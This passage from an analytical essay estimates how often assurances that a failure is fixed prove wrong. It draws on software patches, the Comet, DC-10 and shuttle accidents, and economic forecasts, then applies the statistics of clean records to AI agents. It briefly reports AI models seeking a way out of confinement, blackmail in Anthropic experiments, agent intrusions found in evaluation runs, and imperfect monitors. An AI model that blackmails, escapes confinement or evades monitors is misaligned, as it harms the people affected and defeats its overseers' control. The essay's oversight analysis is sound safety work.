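Google's Project Zero, a security research team, reviews each year's known zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) found that 25% of that year's zero-days were closely related to flaws that were already public. WeLiveSecurity (2021) gives the count as six out of 24, and in some cases attackers had needed to change only a line or two of their code. For the first half of 2022, Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants of patched flaws among 18 zero-days. Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days from all of 2022 (41%) were variants of previously reported flaws.

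The increase from 25% to 41% is weak evidence that patches got worse, because chance could explain it with so few cases and because detection also changed. Project Zero's count of zero-days rose from 25 in 2020 to 58 in 2021, and Stone attributed most of the rise to better detection and disclosure (The Hacker News, 2022). *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024), which Google produced with the security firm Mandiant, gives 106 for 2021, almost twice Project Zero's count.

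More importantly, these percentages are shares of exploited flaws, not of patches. Suppose a company issues 1,000 patches and 20 of them fail. If attackers exploit ten of those failures and ten flaws unrelated to any patch, half of the exploited flaws are variants of old ones, although only 2% of the patches failed. Quoting the 41% as the failure rate of security patches could overstate that rate by a factor of 20 or more.

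The reviews are still useful for judging a claim about a system under attack, because attackers look for whatever a patch left unfixed. Stone (2020) describes four Internet Explorer flaws, all variants of each other, that a single attacker exploited between December 2018 and February 2020. A fix for one instance of a fault may hold for years if only accidents can trigger the others, but not for long if somebody is searching for them.

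### The fix effectiveness factor

Reliability engineers in the defence industry ask how much less often a fault causes failures after a fix. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-189C*, a handbook on improving equipment during development, calls the answer the fix effectiveness factor and defines it as the fraction by which a fix reduces the failure rate of one failure mode, or way of failing. If a mode causes *r* failures per 1,000 hours and the factor is *d*, the rate after the fix is

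*r* × (1 − *d*).

A fault that causes 4 failures per 1,000 hours, with a factor of 0.7, still causes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

The handbook gives a historical mean of 0.70 and a range of 0.55 to 0.85, from a 1990 paper by Ellner and Trapnell. The fault in the example would still cause 1.8 failures per 1,000 hours at the low end of that range and 0.6 at the high end. Each historical figure is an average over the fixes made to one system, so individual fixes must vary more widely than the range suggests. According to a footnote, software fixes may have higher factors.

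A factor of 0.7 means that the fix removes 70% of the failures, not that it has a 70% chance of working completely. In the example, this leaves a rate of 1.2 failures per 1,000 hours. If they arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the next 1,000 hours is 1 − e^(−1.2), or about 70%. If instead seven fixes in ten work perfectly and the other three do nothing, the average rate is still 1.2, but the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 hours is only about 29%. Over 10,000 hours that chance stays at about 30%, while with the partial fix another failure is almost certain. The partial fix is more realistic, since corrective action rarely eliminates a failure mode altogether, according to ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a software company's manual. A claim that a failure will never recur can therefore be false even when the fix prevents most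 of the failures.

The factor also applies only to the faults that engineers try to fix. If those faults account for a share *s* of all failures, the overall rate falls to *r* × (1 − *s* × *d*). In the earlier example, where a shared database caused six of ten data losses a year, a database fix with a factor of 0.7 would leave 10 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) = 5.8 losses a year. Even in weapons programmes, where engineers are expected to address about 95% of the initial failure rate, according to the handbook, a factor of 0.7 leaves about a third of the failures.

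In *Reliability Growth* (2015), a review for the Pentagon, a National Research Council expert panel is wary of these numbers. Engineers usually take the factor from expert judgement or past programmes, and the panel warns that this subjectivity limits the credibility of any forecast that uses the factor. Forecasts are also too optimistic if they ignore faults nobody has seen yet. In the panel's example, engineers find and fix a system's faults in cold conditions, then test it in the heat. It may fail more often than before, even though every fix worked. The panel opposes using the standard models to predict future reliability without thorough validation, which it doubts they would pass.

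### Hospitals and nuclear plants

Medicine and nuclear power have formal systems for learning from failures, but their published figures are harder to turn into rates. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, in *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (2017), reviewed eight years of root cause analyses at one American academic medical centre, covering 302 adverse events that the hospital had to report to the state. The investigators had proposed 731 solutions, most commonly training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event happened again during the eight years, even after repeated analyses.

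That is evidence that investigating an event does not reliably prevent it from happening again, but it doesn't show how often the proposed solutions failed. Event types are broad, so two events of the same type may have had different causes. A hospital may also propose a solution without carrying it out, and some types may have become rarer without disappearing. The review leaves out near misses and anything that staff did not report. Kellogg and colleagues suspect that events recurred because the proposed solutions were weak. That fits the ranking of fixes, but comparing recurrence after weak and strong solutions would be a better test.

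Nuclear regulators share event reports through an international system run jointly by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The Nuclear Energy Agency was concerned enough about recurrence to publish a technical opinion paper on it, *Recurring Events*, with examples and ideas for improvement. Countries submitted 246 event reports for 2015 to 2017, according to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience from the IAEA/NEA international reporting system*. Calculating a recurrence rate from that total would require knowing how many of the events repeated earlier ones and how many earlier fixes had held. The total also depends on national organisations having the staff to write and share reports promptly (Nuclear Energy Agency, 2021), and a country that reports more events may simply be more diligent.

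### Choosing a starting estimate

The figures have different denominators, so an average of them would not describe anything.

| Source | Result | Out of what | Period | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 14.8% to 24.4% wrong | Sampled fixes for bugs found after release in four operating systems | Published in 2011 | Errors nobody had noticed yet |
| Li and Paxson | About 7% incomplete, 5% introduced new errors | Fixes for 3,094 listed vulnerabilities | Database of December 2016 | Second fixes that do not mention the first |
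| Google | 41% variants | 41 exploited flaws | 2022 | Undetected attacks, and bad patches that nobody exploited |
| US Department of Defense | Failure rate of a fixed fault down by 70% on average | Average over the fixes on each system | Source published in 1990 | Faults that testing did not reveal |
| Kellogg and colleagues | Some event types repeated; no rate | Reportable events with a root cause analysis at one hospital | Eight years | Near misses and unreported events |
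| Nuclear Energy Agency | 246 reports; no rate | Events that countries submitted | 2015 to 2017 | Events that countries did not submit |

If a developer claims that one software defect is gone, about 10% seems a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it remains in some form. That figure is a judgement, set a little above Li and Paxson's 7% because their method undercounts. If the claim is that the fix causes no trouble of any kind, including new faults, Yin and colleagues' range is a better guide, and 20% is a fair starting estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong. Both studies cover fixes made before coding agents existed, and the rates may have changed since.

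Developers often announce several fixes at once. If a claim depends on all of five independent fixes working, and each has a 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If any one of the fixes would be enough to stop the failure, the claim is wrong only when all five are faulty, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The number of fixes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the claim needs all of them to work or only one.

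If a developer claims that failures have become rarer, a reader can start by assuming that 30% of the old failures remain, and treat 15% to 45% as normal. The starting figure should be lower if the fix is a barrier with no known way around it, and higher if it is a reminder to staff. If the developer claims that a certain kind of harm will not happen again, the reader also needs to count the failures that the fix was never meant to stop. These may outnumber the failures left by an imperfect fix, as in the data-loss illustration, where they make up 4 of the 5.8 failures.

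### How far the rates apply to retrained models

Many fixes for AI agents, such as separate databases, network isolation and access permissions, are ordinary software that people can inspect, so the failure rates for software patches should apply to them reasonably well. Those rates may be somewhat too low where a capable model is looking for a way out, as OpenAI's agents were. That situation is closer to the one in Google's reviews.

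The fix effectiveness factor assumes that each fault has its own failure rate, which engineers can lower without affecting other faults. Ordinary software often breaks this assumption. The National Research Council notes that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so software does not become steadily more reliable. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues' *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* describes cases where the fix for one bug introduces a second, whose fix may introduce a third. Retraining a model seems more exposed to this problem, since it adjusts the same internal numbers that produce all of the model's other behaviour.

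Nobody appears to have collected effectiveness factors for retrained models across developers, but Anthropic's experiments on blackmail and related misbehaviour allow a rough calculation. Training on plain refusals had a factor of about 0.3, and training on better answers to the same kind of scenario had one of about 0.86, or 0.95 with more data. In the later simulated hacking exercise, the changes between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 had a combined factor of about 0.6. These factors vary more than the military averages, as expected for single fixes.

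These factors also describe results on a test, and the factor in real use may be much lower. In the earlier illustration of training on near-copies of a test, the factor was 1 on the test and 0.01 overall. The problem is milder for the military figures because weapons are not trained on the test, although equipment often does worse in the field than in development tests.

So 0.7 is a reasonable first guess for a retrained model only if the developer has measured the improvement on held-out cases, and even then the range should be much wider than 0.55 to 0.85. Even with a high factor, a widely used model will still fail sometimes. If it misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions and retraining removes 95% of those failures, ten million sessions will still produce about five.

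## Confident predictions in aviation, spaceflight and economics

An average failure rate gives a starting estimate of how likely an assurance is to fail. Finding where the reasoning behind a particular assurance went wrong requires a written record of the assurance and the reasons for it, and a later investigation of what happened. Aviation has the best-documented cases because official investigators publish the letters and test results from before a crash along with their findings.

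### The Comet's return to service

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service in May 1952. On 10 January 1954 a Comet belonging to the British airline BOAC broke up at about 27,000 feet near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC suspended its Comet services. While most of the wreckage was still on the sea bed, a committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board (which advised the government on airworthiness) considered what might have gone wrong. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) lists the possible causes it considered: vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty flying controls, metal fatigue (cracking under repeated loads), a burst pressure cabin and engine trouble. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause, but engineers also modified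 the aircraft to guard against the others.

Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, admitted to the minister that "no definite reason for the accident has been established", but gave an assurance that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested as a likely cause". The Board saw no reason to keep the aircraft out of service once the modifications had passed flight tests. Comets began carrying passengers again on 23 March. On 8 April, 16 days later, another one crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board. It crashed at about the same height and the same time after leaving Rome as in the first accident. It had received the modifications and passed a pressure test in February.

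The committee had both fatigue and a burst cabin on its list, but it had dismissed fatigue of the cabin itself. Its members looked for fatigue in the wings, where cracks had appeared during a test, and for weaknesses in the window panels. They did not suspect the cabin's main structure because de Havilland had pressurised a front section of a cabin about 18,000 times in 1953 before it cracked, and an airliner was supposed to make only about 10,000 flights in its life.

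After the Naples crash, the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre, tested the complete cabin of a Comet that had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. Engineers put the cabin in a tank, filled both with water, and repeatedly pumped more water into the cabin to raise its pressure as a flight would. Water hardly compresses, so a failing cabin would tear without flying apart. An air-filled cabin would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. The engineers also flexed the wings to imitate gusts, and about once every thousand cycles they raised the pressure to a third above normal. After the equivalent of 1,830 more flights, the cabin split open from the corner of a window.

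The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900, compared with 3,060 for the one in the tank. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, doubted that two aircraft would both fail so much earlier than the test suggested. But the lives of nominally identical structures under high stress vary by a factor of at least nine, and these three differed by a factor of only 3.4. The Elba wreckage supplied direct evidence. A fishing boat brought up a piece of cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window, and paint marks on the wings showed that fragments of the cabin had hit them while the wings were still attached. Nobody could salvage the Naples wreckage, and the minister told Parliament that the court had "no positive answer" for that crash (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 February 1955 vol 537 cc388-92*, 1955).

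De Havilland's 1953 fatigue test was misleading because engineers had already used the same test section to prove the cabin's strength, twice raising the pressure to double the working level. This permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest, and so reduced the stress there at normal pressure. As a result, the section resisted fatigue better than the Comets in service. The company's chief structural engineer knew that this could happen but thought that 18,000 cycles left ample margin. The court of inquiry considered his view reasonable for its time.

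Brabazon's assurance depended on a list of possible causes from which a flawed test had removed the true one. He said openly that the cause was unknown, but he did not say how likely it was to lie outside the list. If the engineers had thought there was an 80% chance that they had covered the cause, and that their changes would remove 70% of the risk if they had, they would have expected 44% of the original risk to remain (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). The minister seems very unlikely to have accepted that for passengers. Percy Walker, who led the RAE's structural work, was blunter after he had seen the tank results. Asked at the inquiry to estimate the maximum safe life of a Comet fuselage, he replied that he "shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all", according to The Press' *Comet Inquiry* (1954).

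There was a reasonable case for resuming flights in March. Nobody then expected to recover much more wreckage, and BOAC could have kept the fleet grounded for months and learned nothing. But the engines only reached the manufacturer's works for examination on 21 March, two days before the first passenger flight. By then engineers had armoured the other Comets against a turbine failure. The examination later cleared the engines.

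De Havilland's next repair addressed a known failure mechanism. The company planned a thicker skin and redesigned windows to lower the general stress enough that a stray crack or rivet hole would not be dangerous. The Air Registration Board also decided to require fatigue tests on complete cabins of pressurised aircraft, not only Comets. The redesigned Comet 4 entered service in 1958 and flew passengers for more than 20 years, and no Comet 4 crashed because its cabin burst. But in 1988, cabin fatigue tore away part of the roof of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737.

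### The DC-10 cargo door

The cause of the first DC-10 accident was clear within weeks, so this assurance failed for other reasons. The cargo doors of the DC-10, a wide-bodied airliner made by McDonnell Douglas, opened outwards, so cabin pressure tended to force them open. An electric motor closed four latches. A worker then pulled down an outside handle, which slid a pin behind each latch, shut a small vent door and turned off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were meant to block the handle, and the open vent was meant to stop the aircraft from pressurising.

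On 12 June 1972 these safeguards failed together on an American Airlines flight near Windsor, Ontario. According to the US accident investigators' report, the NTSB's *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), low voltage had kept the latches from closing fully, and the worker forced the handle down with his knee. The mechanism bent and the light went out. The worker pointed out to a mechanic that the vent door was slightly crooked, but the mechanic approved the aircraft for departure. At 11,750 feet the cargo door blew off. Air pressure in the cabin then pushed the floor down into the hold, damaging the control cables that ran through the floor. The pilots landed without rudder control, and nobody died. Later tests showed that about 120 pounds of force on the handle was enough to make an unlocked door look locked.

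On 6 July, the NTSB recommended making it "physically impossible" to close the handle and the vent door unless the pins were in place. It also recommended adding vents between the hold and the cabin, so that losing a door would put less load on the floor. John Shaffer, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, replied the next day. He wrote that all operators were checking the doors every 100 hours and "will incorporate necessary modifications" within 300 hours. He added that further changes were under study and that complete venting might not be feasible. He named two of the manufacturer's service bulletins, which are instructions for modifying an aircraft, but not a third, dated 3 July, which added a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle.

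Nothing required the airlines to do what Shaffer said they would. According to the FAA's account of the Paris crash, the agency had drafted an airworthiness directive, an order with the force of law, but McDonnell Douglas proposed to run its own modification campaign instead and the FAA agreed. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia article, calls this a "gentleman's agreement" and links it to the FAA's dual duty to regulate and promote aviation. A public order would have drawn attention to the fault and helped a competitor, Lockheed.

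Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, made the opposite prediction about two weeks after Windsor. The floor had already collapsed in a ground test in 1970, and he had little faith in what he saw as "Band-Aid" repairs to the door. In a memo to his managers, he predicted that airlines would lose aircraft during the DC-10's service life of 20 years or more unless the design changed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* recounts that Convair's managers decided it was not their responsibility to warn McDonnell Douglas, because they assumed it already knew of the problems. Applegate's forecast was better founded than Shaffer's because it took the floor into account. As long as the floor was weak, a door that opened for any reason could bring the aircraft down.

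On 3 March 1974 the rear cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off shortly after take-off from Paris. BEA, the French accident investigation agency, points out that the floor carried a much heavier load than the one at Windsor. The floor collapsed, the control cables broke, and all 346 people on board died.

The support plate was missing from the door. McDonnell Douglas had finished building this aircraft about three months after it issued the bulletins, and its records listed the plate as fitted, but investigators found that someone had only begun the work. The pins and the warning switch were also out of adjustment, so the worker in Paris could close the handle without unusual force and noticed nothing wrong. Staff could check the pins through a viewing port, but it was too small for easy inspection, and nobody looked.

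The French commission of inquiry criticised the FAA for not making the changes mandatory. The FAA doubts that an order would have saved this aircraft, since the records already showed the work as complete. That is a fair point about an order that relies on paperwork, but a regulator can also send inspectors. The NTSB (1974) noted in a letter that after Paris the FAA was inspecting the DC-10 fleet to see whether airlines had followed the instructions. Anyone who had compared this door with its records would have found the missing plate. The commission also judged the modifications themselves inadequate, and nobody had carried out the measures proposed for the floor.

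The FAA ordered the door modifications within four days of the crash. *AD 74-08-04* (1974) also required a qualified person to check every recently opened cargo door before each flight, and later that month the FAA required a redesigned locking system. In 1975 it ordered airlines to make the floors of DC-10s and three other wide-bodied types able to survive a large hole in the fuselage. Cargo doors caused no further DC-10 crashes.

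### One aircraft or a type of door

The 1975 order treated weak floors as a problem of wide-bodied airliners in general, but the FAA treated the cargo door problem as specific to the DC-10. By its own account, it did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until two more had come open within a month of each other in 1989.

On 24 February 1989, a United Airlines Boeing 747 lost its forward cargo door while climbing out of Honolulu, and the rush of air threw nine passengers out of the aircraft. The NTSB at first concluded that the door had not latched properly, but changed its finding (NTSB, 1992) after the door was recovered from the Pacific floor. Workers had closed and locked the door correctly, but a faulty switch or faulty wiring had then driven the latches open, bending the locks that should have held them in place. After a similar problem on a Pan Am 747 in 1987, the FAA had ordered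 stronger locks, but the deadline for installing them had not yet passed and the United aircraft did not have them.

On 18 March the cargo door of an Evergreen DC-9, another McDonnell Douglas aircraft, opened at take-off. The first officer had apparently let go of the door control before the latches engaged. Incorrectly applied markings made the door look locked, and a faulty switch had disabled the warning light. The pilots lost control and died in the crash.

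Whether the DC-10's failure had come back depends on which features define the class.

| Failure class | DC-10, 1972 and 1974 | Boeing 747, 1989 | DC-9, 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DC-10 cargo door that looks locked but is not | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| A cargo door on any airliner that looks locked but is not | Inside | Inside on the NTSB's first finding, outside on its final one | Inside |
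| A locking mechanism that bends and so fails to protect the door | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Any outward-opening door that comes open in flight | Inside | Inside | Inside |

McDonnell Douglas could truthfully have said after 1974 that it had fixed the DC-10's door. Defining the failure that narrowly suited the FAA much less well, because the FAA was responsible for every airliner. Some of the resemblance between the DC-10's door and the 747's was also visible in advance. The FAA's *Boeing 747-122* describes one outside handle that worked both the 747's latch locks and its pressure-relief doors, much as the DC-10's handle worked its pins and vent. An engineer reviewing the 747 in 1974 with Windsor in mind would have had reason to ask what would happen if something forced that mechanism.

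The FAA eventually chose the option in the last row of the table. Its *Transport Airplane Directorate Memorandum* of March 1992 set standards for outward-opening doors on existing airliners, including those that other companies had added later, and accepted different designs if they were equally safe. The reviews led to numerous directives. They show that many doors fell short of a standard the FAA had written after Paris, but not how many accidents the wider class prevented.

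A wide class takes more work to check, because engineers have to examine many designs that turn out to be sound, but it can catch a fault before anyone dies. In 2003 the FAA ordered airlines to replace insulation blankets in some Boeing 767s because they might interfere with venting if the hold lost pressure. That could have damaged the floor and the control cables, as happened on the DC-10. The change affected about 739 aircraft worldwide.

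### Foam from the Space Shuttle's tank

The Space Shuttle's external fuel tank carried insulating foam, some of which came off during launch. In January 2003 a piece weighing about 1.7 pounds broke off a foam ramp near the front of the tank and struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia. The damage let in hot gas when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established the cause firmly, partly by firing foam at a wing panel and knocking a hole in it. It recommended an aggressive programme to stop debris coming off any part of the tank, especially the area where the piece had broken off.

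NASA replaced the ramp that had failed with heaters to prevent ice. It kept a different kind of foam ramp, which shielded cables and pipes along the side of the tank from the airflow. NASA had seen those ramps shed foam on only two early flights, and removing them might have exposed the cables and pipes to forces that nobody had measured properly. Managers described the new tank as the safest that NASA had built. But about a month before the next launch, an independent panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, judged that NASA had not fully met the recommendation on debris.

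Discovery lifted off on 26 July 2005, and new cameras recorded a piece of foam coming off one of the remaining ramps. The foam weighed about 0.9 pounds, over half the weight of the piece that hit Columbia, but it missed the shuttle. Bill Parsons, the shuttle programme manager, told reporters the next day, "We were wrong", and NASA stopped further launches.

Even after this, the managers may well have been right that the tank was the safest so far. But readers took their claim to mean that the tank would not shed another dangerous piece, which was false. NASA had a sound diagnosis and an effective fix for one ramp, but it had left similar foam elsewhere because that foam had a good record. The record was weaker than it looked, since earlier flights had carried fewer cameras and some losses may have gone unseen.

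The diagnosis of the 2005 foam loss also changed. Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, recalled in his essay *How We Nearly Lost Discovery* that NASA first suspected technicians of damaging the foam while working on the tank. Inspectors then found cracks in the ramps of another tank, which had never flown but which NASA had filled with very cold propellant and emptied as a test. The cracks pointed to temperature changes as the cause, a problem that more careful handling would not have fixed.

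NASA removed the remaining ramps after wind-tunnel tests and calculations to check that the cables and pipes did not need them. Discovery flew again in July 2006. The agency's chief engineer and its head of safety had both opposed that launch because of smaller pieces of foam covering brackets on the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle.

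The shuttles flew 21 missions after the ramps were removed, and all of them returned safely. Foam still came loose, and in 2007 a small piece gouged the tiles on Endeavour's underside. The narrow claim that the ramps would not shed foam again was certain to hold because they were gone, but a claim that the tank would shed no foam would have failed within a few flights. An intermediate claim, that the tank no longer shed pieces large enough to destroy a shuttle, seems to have held. However, astronauts could also inspect the tiles in orbit, which makes it harder to say how far the safe returns were due to the tank.

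### Depressions and financial crises

Economists cannot test an economy the way engineers test an aircraft fuselage in a water tank, and they often disagree about whether an event is an example of the failure that was predicted not to recur. Two well-known predictions show how much these limits matter.

Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, gave his presidential address to the American Economic Association in January 2003. In the published version, *Macroeconomic Priorities*, he wrote that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes", and had been for decades. Macroeconomics had emerged after the Great Depression to prevent another one. He did not claim that recessions were over. Using American performance over the previous 50 years as a benchmark, he mainly argued that governments could gain far more from better long-run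 policies on taxes and incentives than from smoothing the remaining ups and downs in the economy.

He supported this with a calculation. If people dislike risk to a degree *γ*, and their consumption varies around its trend with a standard deviation of *σ*, the share of consumption they would give up to remove the variation is about

½ *γσ*².

Lucas estimated that the standard deviation of log consumption around its trend (*σ*) was 0.032 in the United States from 1947 to 2001. With a risk aversion coefficient (*γ*) of 1, removing these fluctuations would be worth about 0.05% of consumption. A household spending $40,000 a year would pay only about $20 a year to remove them completely.

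From December 2007 to June 2009, the United States went through its worst recession since the 1930s. Output fell by about 4% and unemployment later reached 10%, compared with a fall of more than a quarter and unemployment of about 25% in the Great Depression. Lucas's claim, taken literally, therefore held for the United States. His defenders can also point out that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, lent on a huge scale in 2008, which is roughly what economists had learned from the 1930s. The claim is harder to defend for Greece, where output fell by about a quarter in the years after 2008. But Greece shared the euro and could not set its own monetary policy, so it lacked a large part of the remedy.

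Lucas's inference that further work was a low priority because the problem was "solved" held up worse. The figure of 0.032 comes from a period with no depression or general banking panic, so it measures the cost of ordinary fluctuations. It is of little use for estimating the value of preventing a rare disaster, and preventing one in 2008 took extraordinary measures. Lucas treated depression prevention as finished, but it was more like the railway rules described earlier, which protect people only while somebody keeps applying them.

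Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke in London on 27 June 2017 about the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Banks had more capital to absorb losses, and regulators tested the largest ones against hypothetical downturns. She said it would probably be "going too far" to say there would never be another financial crisis. But she thought the system was much safer and hoped that another crisis "will not be in our lifetimes", adding, "I don't believe it will be". Headlines tended to report this prediction without her earlier caveat.

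Less than three years later, in March 2020, the pandemic set off a rush for cash in which investors sold even American government bonds, normally the safest of assets. The Federal Reserve bought enormous quantities of bonds to keep the market working. The big banks, which the reforms had targeted most directly, held up well. In March 2023 depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months, and were three of the four largest bank failures in American history. Yellen, by then treasury secretary, approved an emergency guarantee for all deposits at the first two.

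Whether this refutes Yellen depends on what counts as a financial crisis, which she did not define. If it means a run that forces the government to step in, there were two within six years. If it means a collapse of lending that causes a deep slump, 2023 does not qualify, and the slump of 2020 came mainly from the pandemic. Her forecast is also hard to test because it covers lifetimes, so a crisis could disprove it at any time but nothing could confirm it for decades.

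The fix had also changed, because a 2018 law and the rules that followed it relaxed requirements for banks of Silicon Valley Bank's size. The Federal Reserve's own review in 2023 concluded that this had made supervision less effective. But stricter rules might not have been enough, because the official stress tests then focused on recessions with low interest rates, and this bank lost money on safe bonds when rates rose. Yellen could fairly object that she had been describing the system as it stood in 2017, but a forecast for several decades also has to allow for the chance that a later government will loosen the rules.

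### Separate errors and a biased sample

These assurances failed for different reasons, so no single check would have caught them all. The Comet's engineers did not know the cause, and had looked away from it because of a misleading test. With the DC-10, the FAA knew the cause but relied on an agreement it did not enforce and left the floor unchanged. NASA's fix worked where NASA applied it but did not cover similar foam nearby. The FAA's view of cargo doors was too narrow for a regulator of all airliners. Lucas drew on a period without the disaster in question, and Yellen assumed that the protections would last and would fit the next shock.

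Someone judging a new claim could ask about each of these, but the cases are not a reliable basis for estimating how often claims fail. People remember the Comet's return to service because of the crash at Naples. If the modifications had happened to work, few people outside the industry would know about Brabazon's letter. The sample therefore contains almost no assurances that held at the first attempt, and it cannot show, for example, how much an unknown cause raises the risk.

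The Boeing 787 is a case that turned out better. In January 2013, after batteries on two aircraft overheated, regulators grounded the fleet. Boeing never established exactly why the battery cells had failed. Like the Comet's engineers, it listed possible causes, about 80 of them, and changed the design to address them. But it also enclosed each battery in a steel box with a vent to the outside, to contain a failure whatever its cause. The aircraft returned to service that spring. In January 2014 a cell overheated on a parked 787 in Tokyo, and the damage stayed inside the box. The incident would have supported a claim that an overheating battery would not endanger the aircraft, even though it would have disproved a claim that the batteries would never overheat again.

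The same bias affects the warnings. Applegate's memo is famous because he was right, but large engineering projects produce many alarming memos about failures that never happen. The redesigned Comet and the tank without its ramps also look well founded partly because no later repair followed them. If either had failed, it would now be seen as one more mistaken assurance. There are better reasons to trust these repairs, chiefly that engineers had tested the cause and then removed it or designed against it, and those reasons were available before anyone knew how the repairs would turn out.

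## How much failure-free use is enough

The 21 shuttle missions that followed the removal of the foam ramps are, on their own, weak evidence that the repair worked. NASA had seen the ramps shed foam on three of the first 114 flights, or about once in 38. At that rate, 21 flights had about a 57% chance of passing without another foam loss even if NASA had changed nothing.

Removing the ramps ruled out a repeat, but many fixes for AI agents only make a failure less likely. Anyone judging such a fix has to rely more on its clean record, a stretch of use in which nobody detected the kind of failure it is claimed to prevent. How long that stretch must be depends mostly on how often the failure happened before the fix.

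### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

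*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of operations without complications, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can rule out a rate above about 3%. A rate of 2% remains quite possible, because 100 operations at that rate would be free of the complication 13% of the time.

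The 5% is the chance of a clean record if the true rate is 3/*n*. The chance that the true rate is higher than 3/*n* is a different number, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. If 20 developers announce useless fixes and each waits this long, about one of them will have a clean record by luck, and that developer is the most likely to publish its record.

### Beating the old rate

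For a fix, the clean record has to be compared with the failure rate before it. If a system failed *k* times in *n* exposures, its old rate was about *k*/*n*. A clean record of *m* exposures rules out that rate once 3/*m* is no higher than *k*/*n*, so the developer needs

*m* = 3*n*/*k*.

Put another way, the clean record has to be long enough for the old system to have produced three failures.

In its first scan, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. Ruling out that rate would take about 3 × 47,000, or 141,000, comparable runs without an incident.

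That shows only that the fix did something. If it had merely halved the rate, 141,000 runs would produce 1.5 incidents on average and would still be clean 22% of the time. Ruling out a mere halving therefore takes twice as many runs. To show that a fix removed more than a share *d* of the failures, when a monitor notices a share *c* of those that happen, the developer needs

*m* = 3*n* / (*k* × (1 − *d*) × *c*).

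| What the clean record has to rule out | Share of failures noticed | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The fix did nothing | All | 141,000 |
| The fix only halved the rate | All | 282,000 |
| The fix only halved the rate | Half | 564,000 |
| The fix removed only 70% of failures | All | 470,000 |
| The fix removed only 90% of failures | All | 1,410,000 |

The detection probability *c* is the share of failures that the developer detects. It matters most when a developer searches thoroughly after an incident and then returns to routine monitoring. If the same monitor produced both counts and missed half the failures each time, the comparison would still be fair, although both true rates would be twice the recorded rates.

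Anthropic's history shows that a clean record can be largely due to poor detection. The earliest intrusions dated from April, but none were known until the scan in late July because nobody had looked for them. The scan's count was probably incomplete, since Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

A developer can estimate the detection probability by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitor finds, though planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. Using several monitors helps less than it seems to, because agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share (Zhao 2026, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*). The estimate therefore also needs separately audited cases.

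The 3*n*/*k* rule also treats the old rate as known, but three incidents could easily have come from a true rate twice as high or half as high. A simple test allows for this uncertainty. If the fix did nothing, each of the three incidents was equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined stretch before and after the fix. When the two stretches are equally long, the chance that all three fall in the first is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. Getting that chance down to 5% takes about 242,000 clean runs instead of 141,000. After a single known failure, the developer needs 19 times the original exposure, not the three times given by the simple rule. With 30 old failures, the two methods give nearly the same answer. So 3*n*/*k* is best treated as a minimum, and a very low one when the failure has happened only once or twice.

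### Runs that were not equal trials

All these figures assume that the runs were independent and equally likely to fail. The 141,006 runs were neither.

Six runs led to the three incidents. Four of the six attacked the same organisation during repeats of one exercise, and they are closer to one failure than to four because they had a common cause, a fictional company whose name matched a real website. Counting each run separately would set *k* at six and require only 70,500 clean runs. Clustered failures make clean stretches more common at the same average failure rate. If the old system would have produced three failures on average, but always in bursts of four, it would have averaged only 0.75 bursts, and the stretch would be clean 47% of the time instead of 5%.

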